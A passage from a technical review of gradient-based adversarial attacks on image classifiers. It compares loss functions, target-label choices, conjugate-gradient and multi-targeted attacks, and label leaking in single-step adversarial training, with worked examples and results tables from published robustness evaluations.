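One remedy is to take smaller steps on values whose gradient keeps changing sign. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) notes that the sign function divides each gradient entry by its own magnitude, √(gᵢ²). It replaces this divisor with the one from the training algorithm AdaGrad, which is the square root of the sum of squared gradients from all steps so far. If a value's gradient alternates between +1 and −1, sign steps keep moving the value by α, while AdaGrad moves it by α, α/√2, α/√3 and so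 on. The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes other attacks that keep the gradient's magnitudes, including one that made images more likely to fool other networks.

### How the loss sets the direction

Let mⱼ be the margin of wrong class j, meaning its logit minus the logit of the correct class. An untargeted attack succeeds once any margin rises above zero. Cross-entropy combines all the margins, and its gradient is

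∇L = Σ pⱼ ∇mⱼ,

where the sum runs over the wrong classes and pⱼ is the probability of class j. The margin loss, also called the CW loss, is simply the largest margin, so its gradient is that of the leading wrong class alone. With two classes, the two gradients differ only by a positive factor and give the same sign step. With more classes, they can point in different directions.

When the network is very confident, every wrong class has a tiny probability pⱼ, so the cross-entropy gradient is tiny too. This is normally harmless because the sign function discards size, but a computer rounds sufficiently small numbers to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the attack does not move. A defence can cause this by scaling up the logits, which doesn't change any predictions. If the correct class's logit is 3 higher than the other in a two-class network, the wrong class has a probability of 0.047.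 Multiplying both logits by 10 increases the difference to 30 and reduces the probability to about 10⁻¹³. The gradient of the margin loss doesn't shrink in this way.

The margin loss has the opposite weakness of ignoring every class except the leader. Take one input value, a budget of 1 and two wrong classes, B and C, with margins

m_B = −1 + 0.8δ and m_C = −2 − 2.5δ.

B is closer at the clean input, but its margin reaches only −0.2 at the right-hand edge. C starts further behind but reaches +0.5 at the left-hand edge, so all the adversarial examples are on the left. The margin loss follows B because it is closer, so the attack moves right and fails. Cross-entropy weights the two slopes in proportion to e⁻¹ and e⁻², which gives 0.29 towards the right and 0.34 towards the left, so the attack moves left and succeeds.

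Cross-entropy isn't always safer, because it can also steer the attack toward the wrong class. If C's margin started at −2.2 instead of −2, cross-entropy would also move right, although C would still be reachable on the left. Each further step would then raise B's probability and lower C's, making a change of course less likely.

A different starting point can prevent this. In the original example, the attack succeeds from 35% of uniform random starts with the margin loss (any start to the left of −0.30) and from 52% with cross-entropy. Restarts and better directions therefore partly substitute for each other.

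### Guiding the early steps

Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, designed the Guided Adversarial Margin Attack (GAMA) to choose better early directions. It maximises

max pⱼ − p_y + λ‖p − p⁰‖₂²,

where p_y is the probability of the correct class, the maximum is over the wrong classes, p is the full list of probabilities at the current point and p⁰ is the list at the clean image. The first two terms are a margin loss on probabilities instead of logits. The third rewards any movement away from the clean output. Its weight λ falls from 50 to 0 over the first 25 of 100 steps, so the attack finishes on the margin loss alone.

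The gradient of the third term weights each class by how much its probability has changed since the clean image. Suppose B's probability has risen from 0.15 to 0.16 and C's from 0.01 to 0.05. B is still the leading wrong class, but C gets four times as much weight because the changes to the image so far have affected it more. Sriramanan's team compare this effect to momentum because it takes account of previous steps.

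This method depends on the starting point because the gradient of the third term is exactly zero at the clean image, where p equals p⁰. The term therefore cannot influence a first step taken from there. GAMA avoids this by randomly setting each value of the initial perturbation to +ε or −ε.

Sriramanan and colleagues compared GAMA with ordinary PGD on ten defended CIFAR-10 networks, using one run of 100 steps for each attack. The networks' accuracy was 2.1 to 5.4 points lower under GAMA than under PGD. Restarting GAMA four more times lowered accuracy by only another 0.1 to 0.4 points. They also tested several versions of GAMA on a network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, to see which parts of the attack mattered.

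| Attack | Accuracy, 100 steps | Accuracy, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with cross-entropy | 55.61% | 56.70% |
| PGD with margin of logits | 54.19% | 55.04% |
| PGD with margin of probabilities | 53.94% | 54.87% |
| PGD with margin of probabilities and third term | 53.73% | 54.96% |
| GAMA | 53.29% | 54.95% |

Most of the 2.3-point improvement with 100 steps comes from replacing cross-entropy with a margin loss. The third term and GAMA's other settings contribute about 0.65 points with 100 steps and nothing with 10. On this network, the choice of loss mattered more than the failure to find a better class early on.

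A second version of GAMA uses the Frank–Wolfe method, which moves the perturbation a fixed fraction of the way towards the corner ε · sign(g) at each step and never needs projection. This version was stronger than the standard one with 10 steps, lowering accuracy to 54.27%, but slightly weaker with 100.

### When one part of the loss dominates

The gradient of the margin loss has two parts, one that raises the logit of the leading wrong class and one that lowers the logit of the correct class. For some pixel values, the two parts have opposite signs, and the larger part determines the gradient's sign. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, argue that some defences make one part dominate, which sends the attack in the wrong direction. In their one-dimensional illustration, the part that lowers the correct logit dominates and pulls the attack to +2, where the classifier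 is still right. The weaker part alone would have led the attack to the adversarial example near −2.

For the first 20 of 100 steps, their margin decomposition attack either raises the wrong logit or lowers the correct one, alternating between restarts. It then uses the full margin loss. The table shows some of their results for CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of 8/255. The ODI column shows results for the output-diversified starts described earlier.

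| Defence | PGD | ODI | Margin decomposition | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Interpolation | 73.05% | 50.85% | 45.07% | 36.46% |
| Feature Scatter | 69.35% | 44.89% | 42.16% | 36.65% |
| Bilateral | 61.20% | 44.73% | 39.39% | 36.61% |
| Sensible | 60.61% | 46.32% | 39.91% | 34.19% |
| Standard adversarial training | 45.32% | 47.23% | 44.70% | 44.45% |

Margin decomposition lowered accuracy by 21 to 28 points on the first four networks and by less than one on the fifth. Replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss made almost no difference on the first four. ODI, which changes the starting point rather than the later directions, achieved most of the reduction that margin decomposition did, so on these networks changing either the start or the directions could get the attack away from the misleading gradient. Neither change was sufficient, since AutoAttack lowered accuracy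 on all four by a further 3 to 9 points.

Margin decomposition also begins with much larger steps than the PGD attack in this comparison, so the table does not isolate the effect of direction. In a separate test that does isolate it, Ma and colleagues ran the same 20-step attack with different losses. Raising only the wrong logit worked better than the full margin loss on the first four networks. It worked worse on the standard network, as one would expect from an attack that ignores half of its objective.

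Label smoothing appears to be one cause of the imbalance. It trains a network to spread some probability evenly over the wrong classes, which makes their logits less sensitive to the input. When Ma's team added it to standard adversarial training, the network's accuracy under PGD rose from 45.32% to 51.15%, but its accuracy under margin decomposition fell slightly, from 44.70% to 44.54%. Someone evaluating the network with PGD alone would have wrongly concluded that label smoothing improved its robustness by almost six points.

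### Changing the loss during the attack

An attack can use more than one loss, since each may have its own weaknesses. In *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022) ran PGD for 50 steps with cross-entropy and then 50 with the margin loss. They tested 25 models from RobustBench, always starting from the clean image with a fixed step size, so that only the loss varied.

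When attacks used a single loss, the margin loss was stronger on 22 models, cross-entropy was stronger on two, and they tied on one. The largest difference was 6.3 points. Switching losses halfway through the attack beat both on all 25 models. It lowered accuracy more than the better single loss did, by an average of about 1 point on CIFAR-10 and 2 points on ImageNet. On one CIFAR-10 model, accuracy was 52.24% with cross-entropy alone, 52.59% with the margin loss alone, and 50.29% with switching.

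Switching between two similar losses had no such effect. When Antoniou and colleagues combined the margin loss with a rescaled version of itself, accuracy stayed within 0.06 points of its value under the margin loss alone. The benefit therefore seems to come from following a different direction rather than from interrupting the attack. They also point out that the first half of the attack acts as an elaborate starting point for the second.

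With the same step-size schedule as GAMA, a version that used all three losses was stronger than GAMA on 11 of 15 CIFAR-10 models, but the difference was 0.2 points or less on 14 of the 15. Since attacks with such different early directions leave models with nearly the same accuracy, better gradient directions would probably find few additional adversarial examples.

### Conjugate-gradient attacks

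Restarts give an attack variety, but each one requires a full run. An attack can also get variety within one run by combining the current gradient with its previous direction. Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, adapted a classical optimisation method for this purpose. Their Auto Conjugate Gradient attack (ACG) computes

sₖ = gₖ + βₖ sₖ₋₁,  xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(sₖ) ),

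where the weight βₖ depends on how the gradient has changed:

βₖ = −gₖᵀyₖ / (sₖ₋₁ᵀyₖ), with yₖ = gₖ₋₁ − gₖ.

For example, suppose the first gradient is (2, 0.2) and the second is (−0.1, −0.8). Ordinary PGD would increase both values in the first step and decrease both in the second. In ACG, y is (2.1, 1.0) and β is about 0.23, so the new direction is (0.36, −0.75). ACG therefore decreases the second value, whose gradient has clearly changed, but keeps increasing the first, because its new gradient is weak compared with the old one.

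Yamamura and colleagues compared ACG with Auto-PGD, a version of PGD with momentum, on 64 RobustBench models. Both attacks used the margin loss, the same rule for step sizes and five runs of 100 steps. ACG had a higher success rate on 63 of the models, usually by 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points and by 6.1 in one case. On about three quarters of the models, a single run of ACG did at least as well as five runs of Auto-PGD.

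The difference seems to come from which wrong classes the two attacks move towards. On CIFAR-10, the leading wrong class changed at least once during the attack for 42.47% of images with ACG and 1.36% with Auto-PGD. Among the images that only ACG fooled, 96.14% ended with a different leading wrong class from the one Auto-PGD had moved towards. This is good evidence that attacks which follow the gradient closely stay with one wrong class, and that moving towards another class can sometimes succeed.

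The choice of direction also matters most in the early steps. On the model with the 6.1-point gap, Yamamura's team tested switching partway between Auto-PGD's ordinary gradients and ACG's conjugate directions. Auto-PGD alone left 49.67% of images misclassified, including those the model already got wrong, and ACG alone left 55.77%. Starting with conjugate directions and switching to ordinary gradients when the step size first halved also gave 55.77%. The reverse order gave 50.85%.

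*Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Yamamura, Oe and colleagues, 2024) reports that the average size of β in the conjugate gradient attack sometimes reached about 500. A value that large makes the new direction almost a copy of the old one, so the gradient has little influence. A revised attack limits β in such cases and uses a different schedule of step sizes. It lowered accuracy by another 0.1 to 0.4 points on most of the 30 robust models tested.

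### Does a steady direction mean a weaker model?

A model might be less robust if its gradient keeps pointing the same way, because an attack then has an easy path to follow. Durgule (2026) examined this in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, using Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing. He trained two small networks of the same design with PGD, one at a budget of 0.1 and the other at 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1. He then attacked 3,000 correctly classified images per network, starting from a random point, and measured the cosine similarity between successive gradients.

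| Training budget | Similarity at the first step | Accuracy under PGD, ε = 0.1 | Accuracy under PGD, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.758 | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| 0.2 | 0.198 | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The directions were much steadier on the network trained at 0.1, which has almost no robustness at the larger budget. The network trained at 0.2 kept most of its accuracy, although its directions were unsteady at first and became steadier in later steps. Durgule concludes that strong robustness does not require steady gradients, and that measuring steadiness should not replace measuring accuracy under attack.

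The contrast is less striking than it looks, because the similarities come from attacks with a budget of 0.1, where the two networks differ by only 2.3 points in accuracy. The 60-point gap appears at a budget of 0.2, where the gradients may behave differently.

Another possible explanation for the second network's 68.24% accuracy is that its loss surface made PGD less effective, which would fit with the unsteady early gradients. In that case, the figure would overstate the network's robustness. Durgule ran PGD with 20 steps and three random starts but tried no other kind of attack, so the experiment cannot rule this out. It also covers only one dataset and one network design, with two convolutional layers, and larger networks may behave differently.

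## Which label should the gradient be computed for?

The label determines which logits an attack raises and which it lowers, and therefore the direction of the gradient. On robust ImageNet networks, attacks that use the true label lower accuracy far more than attacks that target a random class. Running a separate attack for each of several wrong classes usually lowers accuracy slightly further, but the computation grows with the number of classes. On undefended networks, a well-configured iterative attack fools the network on nearly every image, whether it uses the true label or a target label.

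### How the label enters the gradient

Write zₖ for the logit of class k. The cross-entropy loss for label y is then

L(x, y) = −z_y + log Σ exp(zₖ).

Its derivative with respect to zₖ is pₖ for every class except y, and p_y − 1 for y itself. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the image is

∇ₓL(x, y) = Σ (pₖ − 1[k = y]) ∇ₓzₖ,

where 1[k = y] equals 1 for the chosen label and 0 for every other class. Changing the label moves the −1 to a different class and leaves the rest of the formula alone.

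A targeted attack descends this gradient instead of climbing it, so its weights have the opposite signs. Suppose a network gives three classes the probabilities (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) and class 1 is correct. The table shows how strongly each attack pushes each logit.

| Attack | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, true label | −0.10 | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Targeted at class 2 | −0.90 | +0.92 | −0.02 |
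| Targeted at class 3 | −0.90 | −0.08 | +0.98 |

The untargeted attack gives 80% of its upward push to class 2, the runner-up, while the attack targeted at class 3 pushes class 2 down. The untargeted weights are smaller overall, but this doesn't change a sign step.

These weights can reverse the direction of the step for every pixel. Suppose the gradients of the three logits with respect to two pixels are (0.2, 0.2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The weighted sum for the untargeted attack is (0.04, −0.08), so the attack raises the first pixel and lowers the second. For the attack targeted at class 3, it is (−1.24, 0.88), so that attack lowers the first pixel and raises the second.

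In an iterative attack, the weights change with the probabilities. If the untargeted attack reaches (0.50, 0.45, 0.05), class 2 receives 90% of the upward push, so an early lead tends to grow. But the loss still doesn't determine which wrong class the attack ends in. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026), which studies attacks without access to gradients, calls this problem "class drift" and notes that the margin loss avoids it by following the nearest wrong class.

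Adding the first two rows of the table, for untargeted and targeted cross-entropy, gives the weights of the margin loss, (−1, +1, 0). *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) points out this identity and shows that a margin loss on probabilities is a weighted version of the same sum, with the untargeted row multiplied by the probability of the correct class and the targeted row by that of the runner-up. In the example, this gives class 2 about 90% of the upward push, compared with 80% for untargeted cross-entropy and 100% for the ordinary margin loss. On 29 robust models, PGD with the probability-based loss lowered accuracy by 0.03 to 1.56 points more than PGD with the best of three alternatives: cross-entropy, the ordinary margin loss and a rescaled margin loss. Switching between losses during the attack,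 as Antoniou and colleagues proposed, was stronger still on 28 of the 29 models.

### True label or predicted label

The true and predicted labels differ only on images the network already misclassifies. On those images, computing the gradient for the predicted label can make the attack correct the network's mistake.

Suppose class 1 is correct but the probabilities are (0.30, 0.60, 0.10), so the network predicts class 2. An untargeted attack with the true label uses the weights (−0.70, +0.60, +0.10) and makes the error worse. With the predicted label, the weights are (+0.30, −0.40, +0.10). Three quarters of the positive weight is on the correct class, so the attack may well correct the mistake.

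The two labels correspond to different definitions of an adversarial example. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, distinguish perturbations that change the network's prediction from perturbations that make the prediction differ from the image's true label. They note that the two definitions are nearly the same for accurate classifiers. But an ImageNet network with 78% accuracy misclassifies 22% of clean images, and changing its prediction on those images may correct it. An evaluator can avoid this problem by counting every image the network misclassifies before the attack as an error, whatever the attack does to it.

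Kurakin and colleagues nevertheless recommend the predicted label for single-step tests, for the reason given earlier. They also mention using the network's full list of clean-image probabilities, q, as the label. The weight for class k is then pₖ − qₖ. This is zero for every class at the clean image, so the attack needs a random start or some other initial perturbation.

### The least likely class on undefended networks

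Kurakin's team compared the labels on undefended ImageNet networks with a budget of 16 levels. For each network, they perturbed 1,000 random images and measured the share it misclassified. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) later reported success rates for FGSM and BIM on the same two designs.

| Network and test | FGSM | BIM, true label | Iterative, least likely class |
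|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, Kurakin | 65% | 78% | 100% |
| Inception v4, Kurakin | 62% | 73% | 99% |
| Inception v3, Dong | 72.3% | 100.0% | |
| Inception v4, Dong | 61.0% | 99.9% | |

In Kurakin's test, recomputing the gradient raised the error rate on Inception v3 by 13 points, and switching from the true label to the least likely class raised it by another 22. A successful targeted attack also meets the goal of an untargeted one, so the best possible untargeted attack does at least as well as the best targeted attack. Kurakin's BIM, which used the true label, must therefore have missed adversarial examples within its budget, so the 22-point gap doesn't prove that the true label is a poor choice for iterative attacks.

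Dong's results confirm that using the true label does not prevent BIM from succeeding. The attack succeeded on practically every image, and reached 99.6% and 98.6% on two other undefended networks. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum* (2021), a momentum variant of BIM reached 100% on Inception v3, compared with 67.3% for FGSM. The two measures in the table differ slightly, but this cannot explain why Kurakin's BIM was weaker, because his error rates include images that the network got wrong before the attack, which raises them.

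The number of steps doesn't explain it either. Kurakin's team used 20 steps of one level each, while Dong's used only 10, each a tenth of the budget. In earlier experiments by Kurakin's team, BIM stopped improving once the budget ε reached about 48. On Inception v3, their BIM pushed the correct class out of the network's top five on 76% of images, and out of first place but not out of the top five on only 2%. The attack apparently made little progress on the remaining 22%, but the cause is unclear. The step size, the implementation and the particular trained network could each have contributed.

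The choice of label made almost no difference when Engstrom and colleagues attacked a logit-pairing network with many steps at 16/255. Untargeted attacks reduced its accuracy to 0.1%, and attacks toward random target labels reduced it to 0.6%. Kurakin's 22-point gap is therefore better evidence about one configuration of BIM than about labels in general.

### Random targets on robust networks

The order reverses on the adversarially trained ImageNet networks that Wang and Zhang tested with the same budget. They trained three networks on two-step attacks aimed at the most confusing class and compared them with a ResNet-152 that another group had trained on 30-step attacks with random targets. The table gives the networks' accuracy.

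| Network | Clean images | Untargeted, 10 steps | Untargeted, 100 steps | Random target, 10 steps | Random target, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 58.9% | 14.9% | 4.0% | 45.8% | 24.5% |
| ResNet-101 | 61.9% | 18.0% | 6.3% | 45.8% | 26.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 63.9% | 19.8% | 7.4% | 46.5% | 26.6% |
| ResNet-152 trained on random targets | 62.3% | 17.1% | 7.3% | 52.5% | 41.7% |

After 100 steps, the ResNet-50 has 4.0% accuracy under the untargeted attack and 24.5% under the random-target attack. Running only the random-target attack would therefore overstate the network's accuracy under attack by a factor of about six.

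The label used in training also affects the comparison. The two ResNet-152 networks are equally accurate under the 100-step untargeted attack, but the one trained on random targets is 15 points more accurate when the attack also uses random targets. Wang and Zhang suggest that this network's advantage may come from the matching labels and the other group's much larger computing budget.

Kannan and colleagues reported only targeted attacks on ImageNet, following earlier advice that these give a more meaningful measure of accuracy. The advice makes sense for a dataset with so many similar classes, but Engstrom's team point out that robustness to targeted attacks alone is a weaker property than robustness to untargeted ones. An attack aimed at one random class can fail even when attacks aimed at many of the other 998 wrong classes would succeed.

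### Are distant classes out of reach?

Wang and Zhang suggest that distant targets make weak attacks because a slight change can rarely turn an image into something that looks very different. They proposed this for single-step attacks on CIFAR-10, where aiming at the least likely class worked much worse than the alternatives. Kurakin's results show that this explanation cannot hold for undefended networks, because the iterative attack on the least likely class fooled them on at least 99% of images. Can attacks reach distant classes only when the network is undefended?

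The results for robust networks do not support such a sharp division. The 100-step random-target attack made the ResNet-50 misclassify 58% of the images it had originally classified correctly. Some of these images may have ended in a class other than the target, since lowering the correct class's logit can leave any other class with the highest logit. Increasing the number of steps from 10 to 100 lowered accuracy by 21.3 percentage points with random targets and by 10.9 with the true label, so a longer random-target attack might also have fooled the network on some of the remaining images.

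A better explanation is that the budget falls between the distance to the nearest wrong class and the distance to a random one. Suppose an undefended network needs a change of 1 level to reach the nearest wrong class and 2 levels to reach a random target, while a robust network needs 10 and 20. The random target is twice as far away for both networks. But with a budget of 16, targeted and untargeted attacks both succeed on the undefended network, while only the untargeted attack succeeds on the robust one.

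Experiments by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues fit this explanation. They trained several types of network on the same images at resolutions from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 and used PGD to find the smallest perturbation that worked for each image. On their most robust networks, which were mostly adversarially trained, reaching a chosen class took only modestly more distortion than reaching any wrong class. The difference shrank as image resolution increased.

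They also give a theoretical argument for this trend. If every class occupies at least a fraction V₀ of the space of possible images, their bound on the extra ℓ2 distance needed for a chosen target is

2√( ln(1/V₀) / π ),

with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1. This does not depend on the number of pixels, whereas a perturbation that changes every pixel by a fixed amount gets longer as the image grows. For 1,000 classes of equal volume, the extra distance is about 3.0. A change of 16/255 to all 150,528 values of an ImageNet image has a length of 24.3, so the target adds at most 12%. For ten classes and a change of 8/255 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image, the same calculation gives 98%.

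These percentages are not predictions for real networks, because the proof requires the images of each class to be spread widely through the space, and the same team found that real images are concentrated in tiny regions. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence than the theorem, but they don't cover ImageNet's thousand classes. Also, a modest average difference in distance can still produce a large difference in accuracy if many images need perturbations close to the budget.

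### Trying every wrong class

An untargeted attack can also make use of targets by trying several of them. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, proposed an attack called MultiTargeted, which works as follows:

1. Pick a wrong class t and a random starting point.
2. Run PGD to maximise z_t − z_y, the logit of that class minus the logit of the correct one.
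3. Repeat with a different wrong class, and count the attack as successful if any run produces any wrong answer.

MultiTargeted does better than the ordinary margin loss in the previous section's example, where the wrong classes are B and C and only C is within reach. The ordinary margin loss succeeds from 35% of random starts, so it has a 58% chance of success with two starts. MultiTargeted uses one run for B and one for C. The run for C moves left from any starting point, so the attack always succeeds.

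Gowal's team prove that one run per wrong class is enough to find the best perturbation for any linear classifier with a convex allowed region, because each logit difference is linear and has no poor local maxima. Cross-entropy and the ordinary margin loss combine several linear functions into a convex one, which can have a separate local maximum for each wrong class. In a million trials with random linear classifiers and three classes, ordinary PGD with two restarts succeeded on 96.16% of the inputs for which an adversarial example existed. The rate fell to 92.39% when only one of the two wrong classes was reachable. A more robust classifier will usually have fewer reachable classes, so targeting each class separately should matter more.

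Deep networks are not linear, so the guarantee does not extend to them. Gowal and colleagues compared MultiTargeted with ordinary PGD, whose optimiser, loss and step size they tuned. The table gives each network's accuracy under the two attacks, which used the same amount of computation on any given network.

| Network | Gradients per image | Tuned PGD | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's MNIST network | 1,800,000 | 88.21% | 88.43% |
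| Mądry's CIFAR-10 network | 180,000 | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| TRADES CIFAR-10 network | 180,000 | 53.70% | 53.07% |

MultiTargeted was about half a point stronger than the attack with the ordinary margin loss on the CIFAR-10 networks and slightly weaker on the MNIST network. Adding runs with the ordinary margin loss to MultiTargeted lowered the accuracy of Mądry's CIFAR-10 network only to 44.03%, so the two attacks fooled the network on nearly the same images.

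On three robust ImageNet networks, MultiTargeted beat ordinary PGD with equal computation, even when it tried only the two most probable wrong classes. The choice of label also affected how networks compared. Of two ResNet-152s trained on attacks with random targets, the one with added denoising layers seemed more robust than the plain one under ordinary PGD, but the two were about equal under MultiTargeted.

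### The cost with many classes

Trying every wrong class takes one run per class, so the amount of computation grows almost in proportion to the number of classes. The figures in the table are based on 100 steps per run and one starting point per class.

| Classes | Runs | Gradients per image | Wrong classes covered by nine runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 900 | 100% |
| 100 | 99 | 9,900 | 9% |
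| 1,000 | 999 | 99,900 | 0.9% |

Only an image that withstands every run requires all these gradient computations, since the attack can stop at its first success. With the 1,000 steps and 20 starts per class that Gowal's team used on CIFAR-10, a thousand-class network would need about 20 million gradients for each such image. They therefore suggest trying only the classes with the highest logits. AutoAttack also does this, using nine classes.

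A class with a lower logit can be the easier target if the attack closes its gap faster. In the example with B and C, B starts 1 behind and gains 0.8 per unit of movement, so it needs a distance of 1.25. C starts 2 behind but gains 2.5 per unit, so it needs only 0.8. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) ranks classes by this kind of ratio. It divides each class's gap in logits by the length of the corresponding gradient difference at the clean image, which gives the exact distance for a linear classifier under an ℓ2 budget.

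Their attack, MALT, ranks the 100 classes with the highest logits in this way and targets the nine that rank best. On two ImageNet images where AutoAttack failed, it succeeded by targeting the classes with the 18th and 52nd highest logits. The ranking takes 100 extra gradient computations, about as many as one more targeted run. In total, MALT uses 1,900 forward and backward passes per image, compared with 9,727 for AutoAttack.

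Such images are rare, however. On five robust ImageNet networks, MALT lowered accuracy by only 0.02 to 0.06 points more than AutoAttack, which is one to three of the 5,000 test images per network. On four CIFAR-100 networks, the difference was at most 0.07 points. Ranking all 1,000 ImageNet classes instead of 100 did not change the accuracy of the one network tested. MALT's main benefit is speed, and the nine classes with the highest logits seem to be good enough targets for nearly every image.

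Target labels can also be chosen without regard to the individual image. *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* (2025) argues that researchers often neglect the choice of target labels, and proposes choosing the easiest and hardest targets by how similar the classes are in meaning. This would make targeted tests easier to reproduce, because every network would be tested with the same targets. To measure robust accuracy, though, the evaluator needs whichever class works on each image, and the network's logits and gradients are more direct evidence of which class that is.

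### When a new label can replace a new start

A new starting point can help an untargeted attack by steering it towards a different wrong class, as in the example with B and C. MultiTargeted changes the target class directly, so its success depends less on the starting point.

How well this works depends on how linear the network is. On Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, MultiTargeted with one start per class was stronger than ordinary PGD with hundreds of restarts. More restarts barely strengthened ordinary PGD, which suggests that for some images very few starting points lead to a reachable class. Output-diversified starts get a similar benefit by favouring random classes before PGD begins.

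On less linear networks, a run can get stuck even when it targets the right class, so new starting points are still necessary. Gowal and colleagues tested this on two MNIST networks they had trained. They measured how linear each network was by comparing its gradients at random points around test images.

| MNIST network | Tuned PGD | MultiTargeted, same computation | MultiTargeted, nine times as many starts |
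|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, less linear | 91.98% | 92.96% | 92.05% |
| Smaller, more linear | 74.13% | 73.56% | 73.11% |

On the larger network, spreading the restarts over nine classes weakened the attack by about one point, and using nine times as many starts made up nearly all of the difference. On the smaller network, MultiTargeted was stronger even with equal computation.

Attacks with fixed targets can still find adversarial examples that a strong untargeted attack misses. Xie and colleagues combined their probability-margin attack with one other attack at a time on ten robust CIFAR-10 networks. The most useful addition, a targeted attack that tried all nine wrong classes, lowered accuracy by a further 0.05 to 0.52 points.

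## What happens when a model is trained on single-step attacks?

Adversarial training with single-step attacks takes relatively little compute because it needs only one extra gradient per image. However, a model can learn to resist single-step attacks while remaining vulnerable to iterative ones. This may happen because the model learns to infer the correct label from the perturbation, or because its loss becomes so curved that a single gradient points in the wrong direction. Changing the starting point, step size or label during training can prevent this at small perturbation budgets, but most of the remedies that add little compute fail at larger ones.

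### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 networks on ImageNet with batches of 16 clean and 16 perturbed images. They trained one network on FGSM, which uses the true label, and another on single-step attacks that target the least likely class. The table shows each network's accuracy under the attack used in its training.

| Attack in training and testing | Clean images | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
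|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Single-step, least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

The network trained on FGSM was more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. At ε = 8 the difference was 12.1 points, so FGSM must have corrected at least half of the network's mistakes on clean images.

Kurakin's team called this effect label leaking. They say a label leaks if the network classifies an image correctly when the attack uses the true label, but wrongly when the attack does not. They believe this happens because FGSM changes images in a simple and predictable way that depends on the label. For example, suppose FGSM usually brightens one corner of cat pictures and darkens the same corner of dog pictures. The network can then learn to treat a bright corner as evidence of a cat. If it would normally classify a certain cat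 as a dog, running FGSM with the label "cat" brightens that corner and lets the network classify the picture correctly.

The effect vanished when the attack didn't use the true label. This makes sense because a perturbation computed from the image and the network alone adds no information about that label. The effect also vanished with iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied and harder to predict.

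Label leaking can go unnoticed if the attack causes more errors than it corrects. Kurakin and colleagues found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images, at a budget of 0.3, in the MNIST network that Goodfellow's group had trained on FGSM.

Training on attacks that avoid the true label does not make a network robust. Kurakin's team also tested a network trained on single-step attacks that targeted the least likely class, using an iterative attack with the same target. At ε = 8 its accuracy was 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for an undefended network. Training on single-step attacks that used the predicted label barely helped even against FGSM. Accuracy under FGSM at ε = 8 was 40.9%, compared with 37.9% without adversarial training. The reason is unclear, since the predicted label is the true label for most images.

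### Leaking without the true label

Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, found label leaking in networks that had not been trained on FGSM. One CIFAR-10 network, trained on single-step attacks targeting the least likely class, had 92.3% accuracy on clean images. At ε = 16, its accuracy was 90.7% under the attack used in training and 95.2% under FGSM. They argue that leaking is a natural result of adversarial training and doesn't require the true label.

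Na and colleagues attribute this to how the gradient changes along the attack's path. They measured the correlation between the gradient at a clean image and the gradient at its FGSM version, which became slightly negative at budgets between about 1 and 3. A negative correlation means that FGSM can overshoot and end at a lower loss than it started from. They also found that FGSM and the attack on the least likely class lead to points with similar gradients, which would explain why training on one attack changes the network's response to the other.

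This is good evidence that a network can leak the true label without being trained with it. But FGSM still used the true label in the test, and accuracy rose above its clean level only under FGSM. The two explanations are therefore compatible. The attack can supply information about the label, and the shape of the loss can turn that information into a correct answer. The gradient measurements are weaker evidence, because the correlation was only slightly negative and only over a narrow range of budgets.

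### How a network can defeat a single gradient

Adversarial training is supposed to lower the highest loss in the allowed region. With FGSM as the attack, training instead minimises the average of

L( x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y; θ)), y; θ ).

The weights θ determine both the loss at the attacked image and which image the attack produces. Training can therefore succeed either by lowering the loss throughout the region or by changing the gradient so that FGSM picks a harmless point. Wang and Zhang describe the second outcome as a shortcut to a degenerate minimum. The sharp curvature that Tramèr and colleagues found near clean images is an example.

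Suppose the loss along the FGSM direction is 0.2 at the clean image, rises to 3 after 2 levels, and falls to 0.1 after 8. With ε = 8, FGSM produces an image with a loss of 0.1, so training has almost nothing to correct. Yet a change of 2 levels in the same direction lowers the probability of the correct class to 5%.

When this happens suddenly, it is called catastrophic overfitting, a term introduced by Wong and colleagues. In the CIFAR-10 training run described earlier, PGD accuracy fell from 40.1% to zero around epoch 23 of 30. Andriushchenko and Flammarion report that before this change in the network, the average PGD loss was never more than 5% above the average FGSM loss, so a single step was nearly as effective as many.

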